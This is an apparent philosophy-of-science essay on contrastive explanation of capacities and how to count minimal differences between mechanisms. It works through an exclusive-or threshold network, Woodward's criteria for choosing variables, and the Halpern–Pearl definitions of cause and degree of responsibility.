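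The condition is harder to apply when there is only one system. The network that computes exclusive or is the same network that fails to compute inclusive or, so no feature can be present in one case and absent in the other. It helps that Lipton explains "corresponding" as something that would stand to Q as the cause of P stands to P. The network computes exclusive or partly because the weight from h2 to y is −1. A weight of 0 would have made it compute inclusive or, and that weight is absent. The condition is therefore met, but we could apply it only because we already knew what an alternative mechanism would look like.

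The adapted condition is also too easy to satisfy. Suppose your laptop has less memory and a worse fan than your friend's, and would be quick only if you improved both. The memory satisfies the condition by itself, but adding memory alone would leave the laptop slow. Redundancy causes a similar problem. Ylikoski points out that a system can have two mechanisms that each guarantee the same capacity, as engineers intend with the safety systems of nuclear power plants. Removing either one leaves the capacity in place, so to explain why the plant has it, we have to compare the plant with one that lacks both. An explanation by alternative mechanisms therefore needs a set of differences that together would produce the foil, since a single contributing difference may not be enough.

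### One capacity, two foils

The answer to a constitutive question can change with the foil even though the system and its capacity stay the same. The table compares exclusive or with two foils, inclusive or and "and":

| x1 | x2 | exclusive or | inclusive or | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the foil is inclusive or, the answer is h2's negative weight, since a weight of 0 would have given the network that capacity.

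Changing only h2's weight cannot make the network compute "and". When exactly one input is on, h2 does not fire, so its weight has no effect, and h1 alone makes y fire. One way to get "and" is to set h1's weight to 0 and h2's weight to 1, so that only h2 makes y fire. Compared with that alternative, the network computes exclusive or rather than "and" because h1 is enough to make y fire and because h2 prevents y from firing instead of causing it to fire. h1's weight is part of this explanation, but it belongs to the field when the foil is inclusive or.

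Naming a foil doesn't determine which alternative mechanism to use. Ylikoski puts into the field all the parts shared by systems with b and systems with b*. We can check which parts two actual laptops share, but when we have one network and an imagined foil, the shared parts depend on which alternative system we imagine. If we produce inclusive or by setting h2's weight to 0, its threshold belongs to the field and the weight is the difference. If we produce it by raising h2's threshold to 3, the weight belongs to the field and the threshold is the difference. Ylikoski thinks the contrast fixes the background naturally, but this seems true only once we have chosen a particular alternative system.

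### Which alternatives are admissible

The most restrictive policy is to consider only mechanisms with the same architecture, meaning the same units and connections with different weights and thresholds. Every difference we find will then be a difference in something that the actual network has. But there may be no alternative of this kind. Take a simpler network, in which a single unit receives both inputs and fires when w1x1 + w2x2 ≥ t. With both weights and the threshold equal to 1, it computes inclusive or. To compute exclusive or instead, it would have to meet three requirements:

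- t > 0, so that it is silent when both inputs are off.
- w1 ≥ t and w2 ≥ t, so that either input alone makes it fire.
- w1 + w2 < t, so that it is silent when both inputs are on.

No numbers satisfy all of these conditions. If each weight is at least t, their sum is at least 2t, which is greater than t when t is positive. So to explain why this network computes inclusive rather than exclusive or, we have to look beyond its weights and threshold to what its architecture lacks, such as hidden units between the inputs and the output. Ylikoski thinks it quite natural to explain a difference in capacities by the absence of a component.

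We could instead admit any mechanism that somebody could build or that could arise in nature. This fits Woodward's view of interventions. In *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, Cartwright notes that Woodward requires some event to be possible, at least in principle, that would change the variable in the right way. She finds it unclear whether the event must be one that can happen or only one that could have happened. The difference could matter for biological mechanisms, because perhaps no process in our world could give a certain neuron a particular threshold, although one could have done so if biology had been different.

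The most permissive policy admits any conceivable alternative. Cartwright contrasts Woodward with Pearl and with Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who need only a purely conceptual notion of intervention. They replace the old equations with new ones, whether or not anyone could create a system that satisfies them. This is convenient for calculation, but it makes explanation too easy. We could replace the single unit's rule with "fire when exactly one input is on" and call the result the alternative. We would then be saying that the unit computes inclusive or because its rule is not exclusive or, which explains nothing.

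Ylikoski says that spelling out a contrast forces us to state in which respects we think the object could have been different. To explain what a system's parts contribute, it is probably best to start with alternatives that have the same architecture and widen the range only if there are none. But an engineer who wants to redesign the system may reasonably start with everything she could build.

Knowing a system's equations doesn't always reveal its architecture. Cartwright illustrates this with a pencil sharpener designed by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg. A flying kite pulls open the door of a cage, and moths escape and eat a flannel shirt, which makes a shoe drop onto a switch, and so on until a woodpecker pecks the pencil sharp. Twelve structural equations describe the sequence, but indefinitely many machines could satisfy all twelve. In her story, the kite flies one day but the door stays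 shut. Having ruled out outside interference, she looks inside and finds a pulley split in half. The broken pulley explains why the machine fails to sharpen pencils today rather than sharpening them as it did before, but it is not in any of the equations. Cartwright grants that one can add such facts to the equations, but someone has to know about the pulley first. The three equations of the exclusive-or network omit less because they already contain its weights and thresholds.

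### Parts that cannot change alone

When we compare the network with one in which only h2's weight is different, we assume that the weight can change while the rest of the network stays the same. This assumption is called modularity, and Woodward (2002) makes it part of the definition of a mechanism in *What Is a Mechanism?* In *The Manipulated Mechanism*, Goodman-Wilson (2011) calls it highly contentious but defends it.

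Constitutive explanation needs something like modularity. If changing one part also changes the rules that other parts follow, we can't tell how much of the resulting change in capacity is due to the part we wanted to study.

Cartwright thinks it is "far too strong" to require that an intervention can always change one cause without changing the other causal relations. A toaster, which she uses to make a different point, illustrates the problem. The element that browns the bread also heats a metal strip, which expands and releases the toast. If we make the element hotter, the bread should brown faster, but the strip should also expand sooner and cut the toasting short. We can't find out what the browning contributes by changing the element's temperature, because the timing changes too.

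She also describes another kind of modularity, in which separate causes work through separate parts. This modularity makes a machine easier to repair, and she reports that the wartime radar project at MIT apparently required it for sets that would operate in isolated places. But such a machine needs many parts and may become big and unwieldy, so there is often good reason to have one part do two jobs.

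The same problem arises in the exclusive-or network if a single dial sets the thresholds of both hidden units and always keeps h2's threshold one higher than h1's. Raising h2's threshold from 2 to 3 then also raises h1's from 1 to 2. h1 now fires only when both inputs are on, h2 never fires, and the network computes "and". Without the dial, the same change to h2 would make the network compute inclusive or.

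Kuorikoski replies to critics of modularity that we always explain with a model of some specific causal structure. This suggests treating the dial as one part. We can turn it without altering any weight, so the new model is modular in this respect, and it gives a simple explanation of why the network computes exclusive or rather than "and". But we can no longer explain what h2's threshold contributes separately from h1's. A failure of modularity therefore need not prevent us from comparing mechanisms, but it changes which alternatives are available and can make some easier to reach.

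Experimenters can sometimes separate processes that normally run together. Goodman-Wilson describes how Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the electrical behaviour of a squid's giant axon in the mid-twentieth century. Two feedback loops affected the voltage across the membrane, one driving it far down and the other returning it to a steady state. Hodgkin and Huxley broke the loops by holding the voltage fixed with a voltage clamp, which allowed accurate measurements. Their work shows that feedback doesn't make a mechanism impossible to study piece by piece. But the clamp is a value intervention. It can help researchers discover the rules the axon follows, and they can then calculate what would happen if one rule were different. It doesn't produce an axon with a different rule, or show that there could be one.

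### Changing the organisation

An alternative mechanism may have the same parts in a different arrangement. In *How Organization Explains*, as Ylikoski summarises it, he and Kuorikoski argue that changing a system's organisation changes its capacities, just as changing its parts does. A heap of the same parts lacks the system's capacities because it lacks the organisation. Ylikoski thinks that "emergence", as philosophers use the term, is a bad placeholder for organisation, which scientists can investigate empirically. He also thinks that when a whole seems to act on one of its parts, other parts are acting on that part.

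In the exclusive-or network, we can swap the weights on the two connections into y, so that h1's signal arrives with weight −1 and h2's with weight 1. The units and the list of weights stay the same, but the sum at y is now −1 when one input is on and 0 when both are, so y never reaches its threshold of 1. The arrangement of the weights therefore explains why the network computes exclusive or rather than giving 0 for every input.

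This comparison assumes that the parts behave in the new arrangement as they did in the old one. Cartwright says a feature has a "stable capacity" when it makes the same contribution across a wide range of arrangements. (She uses "capacity" for what a feature contributes, whereas Ylikoski uses it for what a whole system can do.) For example, a mass attracts other masses wherever it is, and physicists find the total force by adding the separate forces as vectors. When we know the contributions and the rule for combining them, we can work out what a new arrangement would do. She thinks few of the mechanisms on offer in the natural and social sciences fit this simple pattern. The exclusive-or network does, because each signal into y contributes its value times its weight, and the contributions add up. A living neuron might change when its connections changed, and the organisation would then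 not account for the whole difference in the system's capacity.

### A schema with three blanks

We can now define a minimal difference. Suppose that a system has mechanism M and capacity k. To look for the smallest difference that would have given it another capacity, we have to fill in three blanks:

- **The foil.** Which capacity, k*, might the system have had instead of k?
- **The permitted interventions.** Which changes to M may we make, singly or together?
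- **The measure of size.** When is one set of changes smaller than another?

A set of permitted changes is a minimal difference if making all of them would give the system k* and no smaller set of permitted changes would. We explain why the system has k rather than k* by citing the features of M that these changes would alter.

This schema takes from Ylikoski's formula both the foil and the idea that both sides of an explanation are contrastive, but the formula has no measure of the size of a difference. The schema takes its permitted interventions from Pearl and Woodward and extends them to cover changes to a mechanism's rules as well as to the values of its variables.

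A mechanism can have more than one minimal difference from a foil, or none. Suppose the foil is inclusive or, we may change any weight or threshold in the exclusive-or network, and we measure a difference's size by how many of these numbers we change. Setting h2's weight to 0 is then a minimal difference, and so is raising its threshold to 3. The single unit has no minimal difference from exclusive or if we may change only its weights and threshold, because no such change lets it compute exclusive or.

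A minimal difference can also fail to exist when there are many alternatives. Suppose we measure the size of a difference by how much a weight or threshold changes. Any threshold above 2 keeps h2 silent, so 2.1 works, as does 2.01. However small a change we choose, a smaller one would also make the network compute inclusive or. We could avoid this by allowing only whole-number weights and thresholds, but that restricts the permitted interventions.

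The size of a change can also depend on how we write the model. Cartwright mentions that one could multiply every cause in the pencil sharpener's equations by a variable that is 1 when the machine's parts are all in place and working properly and 0 otherwise. Setting this variable to 0 would remove the machine's capacity to sharpen pencils by kite. This changes only one variable in the model, but the corresponding physical change could be a split pulley or a whole machine in pieces.

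## What counts as one intervention

We have to define one change before we can meaningfully count the changes between a mechanism and an alternative. With Cartwright's extra variable, splitting a pulley and wrecking the machine can each count as one change. Nobody would choose that variable for a serious comparison, but sensible descriptions of a mechanism also give different counts.

### Counting the same difference in three ways

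In the exclusive-or network, there are at least three candidates for a single change:

- **One parameter.** We alter one weight or threshold. There are nine of these numbers, because h1, h2 and y each have two incoming weights and a threshold.
- **One rule.** We replace the whole equation for h1, h2 or y with another that also has two weights and a threshold.
- **One held value.** We hold a unit at the same value on every input.

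*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls holding a variable at a value a hard intervention, and replacing the rule that sets its value a soft one. Altering one parameter resembles what the paper calls an interventional, which turns the existing rule into a new one and can therefore keep part of it.

When the foil is inclusive or, the count is one whether the unit is a parameter, a rule or a variable held fixed. Setting h2's weight in the rule for y to 0 alters one parameter and one rule, and holding h2 at 0 has the same effect on y. The three counts differ when the foil is "and".

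Two parameter changes are enough for "and", since we can set the weights of h1 and h2 in the rule for y to 0 and 1. One is never enough, whichever unit we choose:

- **A change to h1.** When both inputs are on, h2 fires and subtracts 1 at y. The sum at y is then at most 0, so y stays silent when it should fire.
- **A change to h2.** h1 still fires whenever an input is on, so h2 would have to cancel it for each input alone but not for both together. If we lower h2's threshold until one input makes it fire, two inputs also make it fire. If we change one of its input weights, the other input still can't make it fire alone.
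- **A change to y.** The sum at y is now 1 with one input on and 0 with both, and we need the first to fall below the threshold and the second to reach it. No single threshold does this. Changing h2's weight leaves the first sum at 1, and h1's weight would have to be both less than 1 and at least 2.

If we count rules, one change is enough, because both of the altered weights belong to the rule for y.

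Holding units at fixed values can't produce "and". If we hold h1, h2 can only lower the sum at y, so turning on the second input can't make y start firing. If we hold h2, y depends only on h1, which doesn't distinguish one input from two. Holding both h1 and h2, or y itself, makes the output constant. Holding an input also fails, because "and" depends on both inputs and the output would no longer depend on the held one.

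So the distance from exclusive or to "and" is two, one or undefined, depending on the unit. The choice can also reverse a comparison between two alternative mechanisms that have the same capacity:

| Route to "and" | Parameters altered | Rules altered |
|---|---|---|
| Set y's weights on h1 and h2 to 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Raise the thresholds of h1 and h2 to 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Set both of h2's input weights and its threshold to −1 | 3 | 1 |

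On the last route, h2 fires unless both inputs are on, so it cancels h1 when only one input is on but not when both are. This requires changing both of h2's weights and its threshold. Each weight must be at least as large as the threshold while the sum of the weights falls below it, which is possible only if all three numbers are negative, and all three start out positive. Rewriting h2 therefore changes three parameters and one rule, while raising the two hidden thresholds changes two parameters and two rules, so which change is smaller depends on whether we count parameters or rules.

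### Looking for a natural unit

If one intervention changes one variable, then the number of interventions depends on how we choose the variables. Geiger and colleagues call an intervention atomic when it targets only one variable, but a variable can take any kind of value, including a pair of numbers. Changing y's weights from 1 and −1 to 0 and 1 is therefore a joint setting of two variables if each weight has its own variable, but atomic if we represent both weights by one variable whose value is the pair.

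Geiger and colleagues also describe splitting a variable. Suppose a variable's value is a whole number and an operation fixes its tens digit at 4. This edits only part of the variable. In a second model, where each digit has its own variable, the same operation sets one variable completely. Changing 352 to 741 changes one variable in the first model and three in the second.

Geiger and colleagues offer a formal test for whether a family of operations behaves like ordinary settings of variables. Operations on different targets must give the same result in either order, and when two operations have the same target, the later one must override the earlier. Flipping a unit, so that it fires exactly when it would have been silent, fails the test because flipping it twice restores the original rule. Fixing digits passes, and so does fixing whole numbers. Geiger and colleagues don't discuss this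 network, but setting parameters, replacing rules and holding values also pass if we take each family by itself, so we can't use the test to choose between these three.

Spirtes shows in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that two descriptions can contain exactly the same information and still differ in what counts as a single change. Two particles lie on a line at positions 2 and 3. Let C be twice the first position plus the second, and let D be the first plus twice the second, so that C is 7 and D is 8. Anyone who knows C and D can work out the positions. If we move the first particle to 0 and leave the second alone, C falls to 3 and D to 6, so changing one position changes both C and D. Now suppose C falls from 3 to 0 while D stays at 6. The first particle must go from 0 to −2 and the second from 3 to 4, so changing C alone requires moving both particles.

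We can do the same with y's weights by recording their sum, currently 0, and their difference, currently 2. Setting h2's weight to 0 changes both numbers, but swapping the two weights changes only the difference.

Spirtes denies that locality settles which variables to use in general. He accepts the intuition that moving one particle is a local change and altering C alone is not, since the particles occupy separate regions of space and nothing could reliably change C while leaving D alone without a faster-than-light signal. But he argues that a prediction about a manipulation holds even if the manipulation happens by accident, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could produce it reliably. He also points out that many of the things scientists study, such as a country's inflation and its GDP, don't occupy separate regions. The second argument seems stronger. Locality also does little to settle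 the unit of intervention in an artificial network. Each weight has its own place in a computer's memory, which favours counting parameters, but each binary digit of each weight has its own place too.

Some variables, if we allow them, make ideal interventions impossible. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, imagines an experimenter who gives a patient a painkiller to find out whether her headache causes her rash. The patient is allergic to apples, and we can define a variable that is 1 if she eats apples *or* takes no painkiller. This variable can affect the rash through the apples, and its definition guarantees that it is correlated with taking the painkiller. But an ideal intervention must not be correlated with a separate cause of the outcome, so giving the painkiller isn't one. We can define a similar variable for any other treatment, so no ideal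 intervention on the headache is possible.

Hoffmann-Kolss would exclude variables whose values lump together causal powers that are too different. A variable for eating apples or apple products is acceptable, because the effect depends on whether the patient swallows the substances in apples. This proposal removes the absurd cases, but it doesn't tell us whether to represent y's weights by one variable or two, since the weights have the same kind of causal power.

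We might instead count independent mechanisms, meaning things that can change while the rest stay the same. Woodward's definition of a mechanism suggests treating each unit's rule as one mechanism. But y's two weights can also change independently of each other, so the rule isn't the smallest thing that meets the standard. Counting rules is also coarse. Together, h1 and h2 indicate whether no inputs, one input or both inputs are on, so a new rule for y can turn the network into any of the seven other functions that depend only on how many inputs are on. Counting couldn't rank these seven, because each would be one change away. The dial from the previous section causes the opposite problem, because altering both hidden thresholds is one change in a network with the dial and two in a network without it.

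Counting physical acts is no better. Turning the dial is one act that alters two parts, and starting a training run is one act that may alter every weight in a large network, while a patient who lowers her cholesterol by dieting performs hundreds of acts to change one thing. Spirtes adds that people often assume that passing a law or giving someone a drug manipulates a single variable, when they typically don't know whether it does, so the act may be fat-handed.

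We also can't count interventions by counting the causes of a change. If a researcher tosses one coin to decide whether a patient gets both a drug and a diet or neither, a single cause sets two variables. If she tosses a separate coin for each, there are two causes, but a patient who gets both receives the same treatment as before. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, allow a manipulation to set several variables jointly but require the variables to be independent of one another afterwards. Only the separate coins meet this requirement. The rule is sensible for designing experiments, but it doesn't make the treatment bigger in one case than in the other.

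A more basic reason not to count acts or causes is that both belong to the history of a change. Two engineers might build an exclusive-or network and an "and" network from scratch, without converting one into the other. The networks would still differ in their weights, and a constitutive explanation is about that difference.

### One description, several changes

Even if we count a variable as one unit, setting it to a particular value may not be one definite change. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value we set does not determine the values of the underlying variables that produce the effect.

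Their example is total cholesterol. Researchers once thought that high cholesterol caused heart disease, and later found that it came in two kinds, with LDL promoting the disease and HDL protecting against it. Spirtes and Scheines construct a simplified case with invented numbers:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
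| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

The instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" is ambiguous because a doctor can follow it in two ways, one giving a patient a 0.1 probability of heart disease and the other 0.8. In the example's imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. The overall rate of heart disease is about 0.48, so the same instruction could greatly reduce a patient's risk or greatly increase it.

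A researcher who is asked what setting total cholesterol to medium does could honestly give the whole range of possible effects, assign probabilities to the different ways of doing it, or answer "can't tell". It would be misleading to report one of the possible effects as *the* effect, and a randomised trial would produce this kind of answer. If the trial used a drug that happened to raise HDL, its result would be near 0.1, and the data would not show that another drug might have given 0.8.

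The ambiguity also affects how many changes we count. Imagine a patient who goes from high HDL and low LDL to low HDL and high LDL, which raises her risk from 0.1 to 0.8. Her total cholesterol is medium before and after, so we count no changes in total cholesterol but two in its components.

A variable that lumps things together isn't always a bad choice. In their next example, Spirtes and Scheines change the probabilities so that the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whatever its makeup. Setting total cholesterol to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease in the example, whose probability is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Dong (2022) generalises the point in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, arguing that we can only say whether an intervention is well defined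 once we have said which effect interests us. The Alignment Forum post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* uses a similar standard, by which a variable is a good choice if it has the same effect however the lower-level details bring it about.

The exclusive-or network behaves in the same way. "Stop h2 from affecting y" describes one change, but we can make it by setting the weight from h2 to y to 0 or by raising h2's threshold to 3. If a second output, z, copies h2, only the first method leaves z working. The two methods therefore count as one change if we want to explain only y, but as different changes if we also want to explain z.

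### Woodward's criteria for choosing variables

Woodward thinks that some choices of variables are better than others for causal explanation, and he has proposed criteria for telling which. The ones that matter most here are:

- We can set each variable independently of the others.
- Setting a variable has an unambiguous effect on whatever we want to explain.
- Researchers can actually manipulate and measure the variable.
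- The relations between the variables are stable, so they continue to hold when circumstances change.
- The relations are sparse, so each variable depends directly on few others.

We can sometimes choose between one variable and two by checking whether the two can be set independently. Woodward discusses a train that reaches the station by either a left-hand or a right-hand track, depending on a switch. Suppose it took the right-hand track. If we use one variable for each track and hold the left-hand one at "no train", then taking the train off the right-hand track stops it from arriving, so its presence on that track seems to have made a difference. If we use a single variable for the switch's position, the position makes no difference, since the train arrives either way. When the switch always sends the train down exactly one track, we can't set the two track variables independently, which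 counts in favour of the single variable.

The criteria also favour HDL and LDL over total cholesterol, at least when the risk depends on the proportions of the two. They are less decisive about the network. An engineer can set each weight or replace each rule independently, and either change has a definite effect. Treating rules as the variables gives a sparser model, while treating parameters that way allows finer predictions. Practical manipulability depends on who is intervening. A neuroscientist who can silence a cell but can't adjust a single connection has a reason to count held values that the engineer lacks.

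Woodward denies that this makes causal claims depend on anyone's interests. The goals he has in mind are broad, such as explaining causes rather than merely predicting, not particular researchers' preferences. Once we specify the goal, he argues, facts about the system determine which variables serve it well. He also allows researchers to study different features of the same system, one looking at individual ion channels and another at the whole circuit of a neuron.

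Others give practical considerations a larger role. Dong regards the choice of variables as highly pragmatic and would replace the question "Is X a cause?" with "Should we use X as a cause in this kind of study?" Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, thinks we should justify our choices by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, finds Woodward's criteria hard to apply to the contested concepts that social scientists must use. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, objects that interventionism has no effective constraints on variables.

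The data may offer more objective help. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) break data down into statistically independent components and use these to detect ill-defined variables. A method like this might reveal that total cholesterol is a mixture before anyone has identified HDL. It is less useful for the exclusive-or network, where we already know every weight and threshold and only need to decide how to group them.

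So Woodward's criteria seem to settle what counts as one intervention only relative to a purpose, though some answers are still wrong given that purpose. Suppose a technician can repair the network only by replacing whole units, while a designer can adjust each weight. The technician is right that one replacement would turn exclusive or into "and", and the designer is right that it takes two adjustments. Neither could reasonably treat the sum and difference of y's weights as the basic variables, because nothing either of them does changes only one of these.

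### Trusting only stable rankings

If no unit is uniquely correct, one reply is to give up exact counts and call one alternative smaller than another only if it is smaller under every reasonable unit.

The reply depends heavily on the word "reasonable". If we allowed every recoding that preserves information, almost no comparison would hold under all of them. Suppose we list how much each parameter of the actual network would have to change to produce each of two alternatives. Unless one list is a multiple of the other, we can recode the parameters so that one new variable measures movement from the actual network towards the first alternative and another measures movement from the first alternative to the second. The first alternative is then one change away and the second is two. If we swap the alternatives' roles in the recoding, the ranking reverses.

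The reply is more useful with a shorter list of units. Suppose we accept only parameters and rules. Of the three routes to "and" in the table above, rewriting y's weights is the smallest or tied for smallest in both units, and each of the other routes is larger in one of them. We can therefore prefer it without deciding which unit is better. We can't rank the other two routes, because raising the thresholds changes fewer parameters and rewriting h2 changes fewer rules.

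But if the network has the dial, one turn raises both thresholds, so an engineer who counts the controls she has to adjust will find this route smaller than rewriting y's two weights. Adding controls to the list of units removes the preference on which the parameter and rule counts agreed. Her choice of unit isn't arbitrary, since the dial is really there, but someone who had seen only the three equations wouldn't have known to include it.

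## Counting interventions

Even after we settle on a unit of change, "smallest" can mean two things. Suppose a ceiling light has a fuse and three bulbs that work independently, and any one bulb is enough to light the room. To stop it from lighting the room, we could remove either the fuse or all three bulbs. If removing one part counts as one change, the first method takes one change and the second takes three.

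A set of changes is irreducible if we can't drop any of them and still get the result. Removing all three bulbs is irreducible, because a single remaining bulb would still light the room. A set with the fewest members is always irreducible, because if we could drop one of its changes, the rest would be a smaller set that worked. But an irreducible set may not have the fewest members, since removing the fuse alone also darkens the room. The schema for a minimal difference requires that "no smaller set" of changes would give the system the foil capacity, which could mean either that the set is irreducible or that it has the fewest members.

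The smallest set of changes that would leave the room dark tells us how far the working light is from one that fails. It is a poor guide to why the light works, because it includes the fuse but not the bulbs. If we list every irreducible set, meaning every set that darkens the room but would not do so with any change left out, we get both the fuse and the bulbs. We still leave out the lampshade, because any set that included removing it would darken the room without that change.

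A set of changes is irreducible only if no smaller subset of it works, so we have to check what happens when we drop several changes together as well as one at a time. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns it on or off. The fuse has blown, but the switches are set so that the light would otherwise be on. An electrician replaces the fuse and flips both switches, and the light comes on. If she had left out any one of these three changes, the stairs would have stayed dark, but she could have left out both flips, so the set is not irreducible.

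### The Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Pearl use irreducibility in their definition of an actual cause in *Causes and Explanations*. An actual cause is a cause of a particular event, such as one fire or one election result. A simple test for such causes, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. The test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw doesn't pass the test, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

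Halpern and Pearl apply the but-for test after changing some of the other facts. In their notation, M is a causal model and u is its context, meaning the values that the model takes as given. X is a set of variables with actual values x, and φ is the outcome. "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that φ is true in the model in that context, and "[X ← x′]φ" means that φ would be true if we set X to x′. As Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, state the original version, X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

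- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- **AC2.** We can divide the model's variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find values x′ and w′ such that:
  - (a) Changing X and W together prevents the outcome: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ.
  - (b) Changing W alone does not prevent it, even if we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values z\*: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z.
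- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Suzy's throw meets the conditions if W contains Billy's throw and we suppose that he doesn't throw. The bottle then breaks if she throws and stays whole if she doesn't. Billy's throw passes (a) if we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, but it fails (b). His rock did not in fact hit the intact bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, as (b) allows, the bottle stays whole even though he throws.

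AC3 prevents irrelevant facts from becoming part of a cause. Without it, Suzy's throwing a rock and sneezing would together count as a cause of the bottle breaking. AC3 requires that no smaller part of a cause also qualify as a cause, but a cause can still have more members than another cause of the same effect.

In the original version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, every cause has exactly one member, because we can always move the others into W. They later revised AC2, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) showed that a cause could then have more than one member.

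Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further by holding the variables in W at their actual values. AC2 then requires only that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, where w are the actual values of W. For example, lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match there, and either would have been enough to burn it down. We can no longer test the lightning by supposing that the match wasn't dropped, so neither is a cause by itself. Together they are a cause, and each is part of it. If we apply this version to the ceiling light, the fuse is one cause of the room being lit and the three bulbs together are another, and both causes satisfy AC3.

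The choice of variables matters here too. Halpern adds variables to the forest model that record whether the fire started from lightning only, from the match only or from both. If we hold "lightning only" and "match only" at their actual value, false, removing the lightning prevents the fire in the model. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself. Halpern considers this a strength of his definition, because anyone who adds such variables presumably cares about how the fire started.

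### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern use a count to measure how much a cause matters. Suppose eleven people vote and Mr B beats Mr G. If the result is 6–5, any one of B's voters could have changed it by switching sides. If it is 11–0, none of them could have changed it alone. The original definition of causation counts every vote for B as a cause in both elections, but a single vote seems less important in the landslide.

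They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes we have to make before that cause alone decides the outcome. (This k is a number, not the capacity k in the schema.) Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

At 11–0, we can make one voter decisive by moving five of the others to Mr G, making the score 6–5. Moving four would not be enough, because B would lead 7–4 and would still win 6–5 if that voter switched. So k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, each of B's voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1.

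| Result | k | Responsibility of each of B's voters |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

These numbers add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide, so they are not shares of the credit. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they don't behave like probabilities.

In these elections, k + 1 is the size of the smallest irreducible set of switched votes that includes the voter in question. The measure works the same way for the ceiling light, where the fuse has responsibility 1 and each bulb has responsibility 1/3, because we would have to take out two other bulbs before that bulb became decisive. The measure ranks the fuse above the bulbs without leaving the bulbs out, so it avoids the main drawback of looking only for the fewest changes.

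The degree of responsibility can depend on which changes we permit. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is decisive and has responsibility 1. But then we have to imagine that Billy throws and misses even without Suzy's rock getting there first, although the story says his aim is perfect. Chockler and Halpern allow us to exclude such unreasonable situations. If we exclude this one, we have to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, and Suzy's responsibility falls to 1/2.

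### From events to capacities

An election result is a single event, whereas a constitutive explanation concerns what a system would do across a range of conditions. To count the changes that separate one capacity from another, we have to adapt the definition in four ways:

- **The outcome.** φ has to describe what the system does on every input, for example "y is 1 on exactly the inputs where x1 and x2 differ".
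- **The factors.** We change weights and thresholds, not the values that units take during one run. We can do this formally by adding a variable for each parameter.
- **The range.** Each change has to stay in place for every input. We can't use one weight when both inputs are on and another when only one is.
- **The foil.** Halpern and Pearl ask only whether φ would have been false. We need to know whether the system would have had a particular other capacity.

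In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman study what causes a whole system to meet a requirement, rather than what causes a single event. They work on model checking, in which a program checks whether a design meets a specification, such as "every request eventually receives a grant", in all its possible runs. They ask how responsible each state of the system is for meeting the specification. In their example, three states each have responsibility 1/3, because a designer would have to remove the grant from all three to violate the specification. Another state has responsibility 1, because removing its grant alone would violate the specification.

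This is close to asking what a component contributes to a capacity. But Chockler and colleagues change facts about states, not the rules that govern the system, and they count any violation of the specification. Applying their measure to weights and particular foils extends their work by combining it with Ylikoski's contrasts.

For the extension, we must also change AC2(b), which requires the system to keep its original capacity when we change only W. Suppose we want to turn exclusive or into "and" by setting the weights of h1 and h2 in the rule for y to 0 and 1. If we change only h1's weight, y never fires, and if we change only h2's weight, the network computes inclusive or. Either change alone stops the network from computing exclusive or without making it compute "and". So we should require only that changing W alone doesn't produce the foil capacity. Each weight then has responsibility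 1/2 for the network's computing exclusive or rather than "and". Each would have responsibility 1 if we asked only what would stop the network from computing exclusive or.

Weights also complicate the count because they can take any number of values, whereas a vote can only switch to the other candidate. Suppose we set h1's weight to 1¼, h2's weight to −¾ and the threshold to ½ in the rule for y. With both inputs on, the sum at y is ½, which just reaches the threshold, so the network computes inclusive or. If we leave either weight as it was, the sum is at most ¼, and if we leave the threshold at 1, a sum of ½ is too small. All three changes are therefore necessary at these values. But we could have got the same capacity by setting h2's weight to 0 and changing nothing else.

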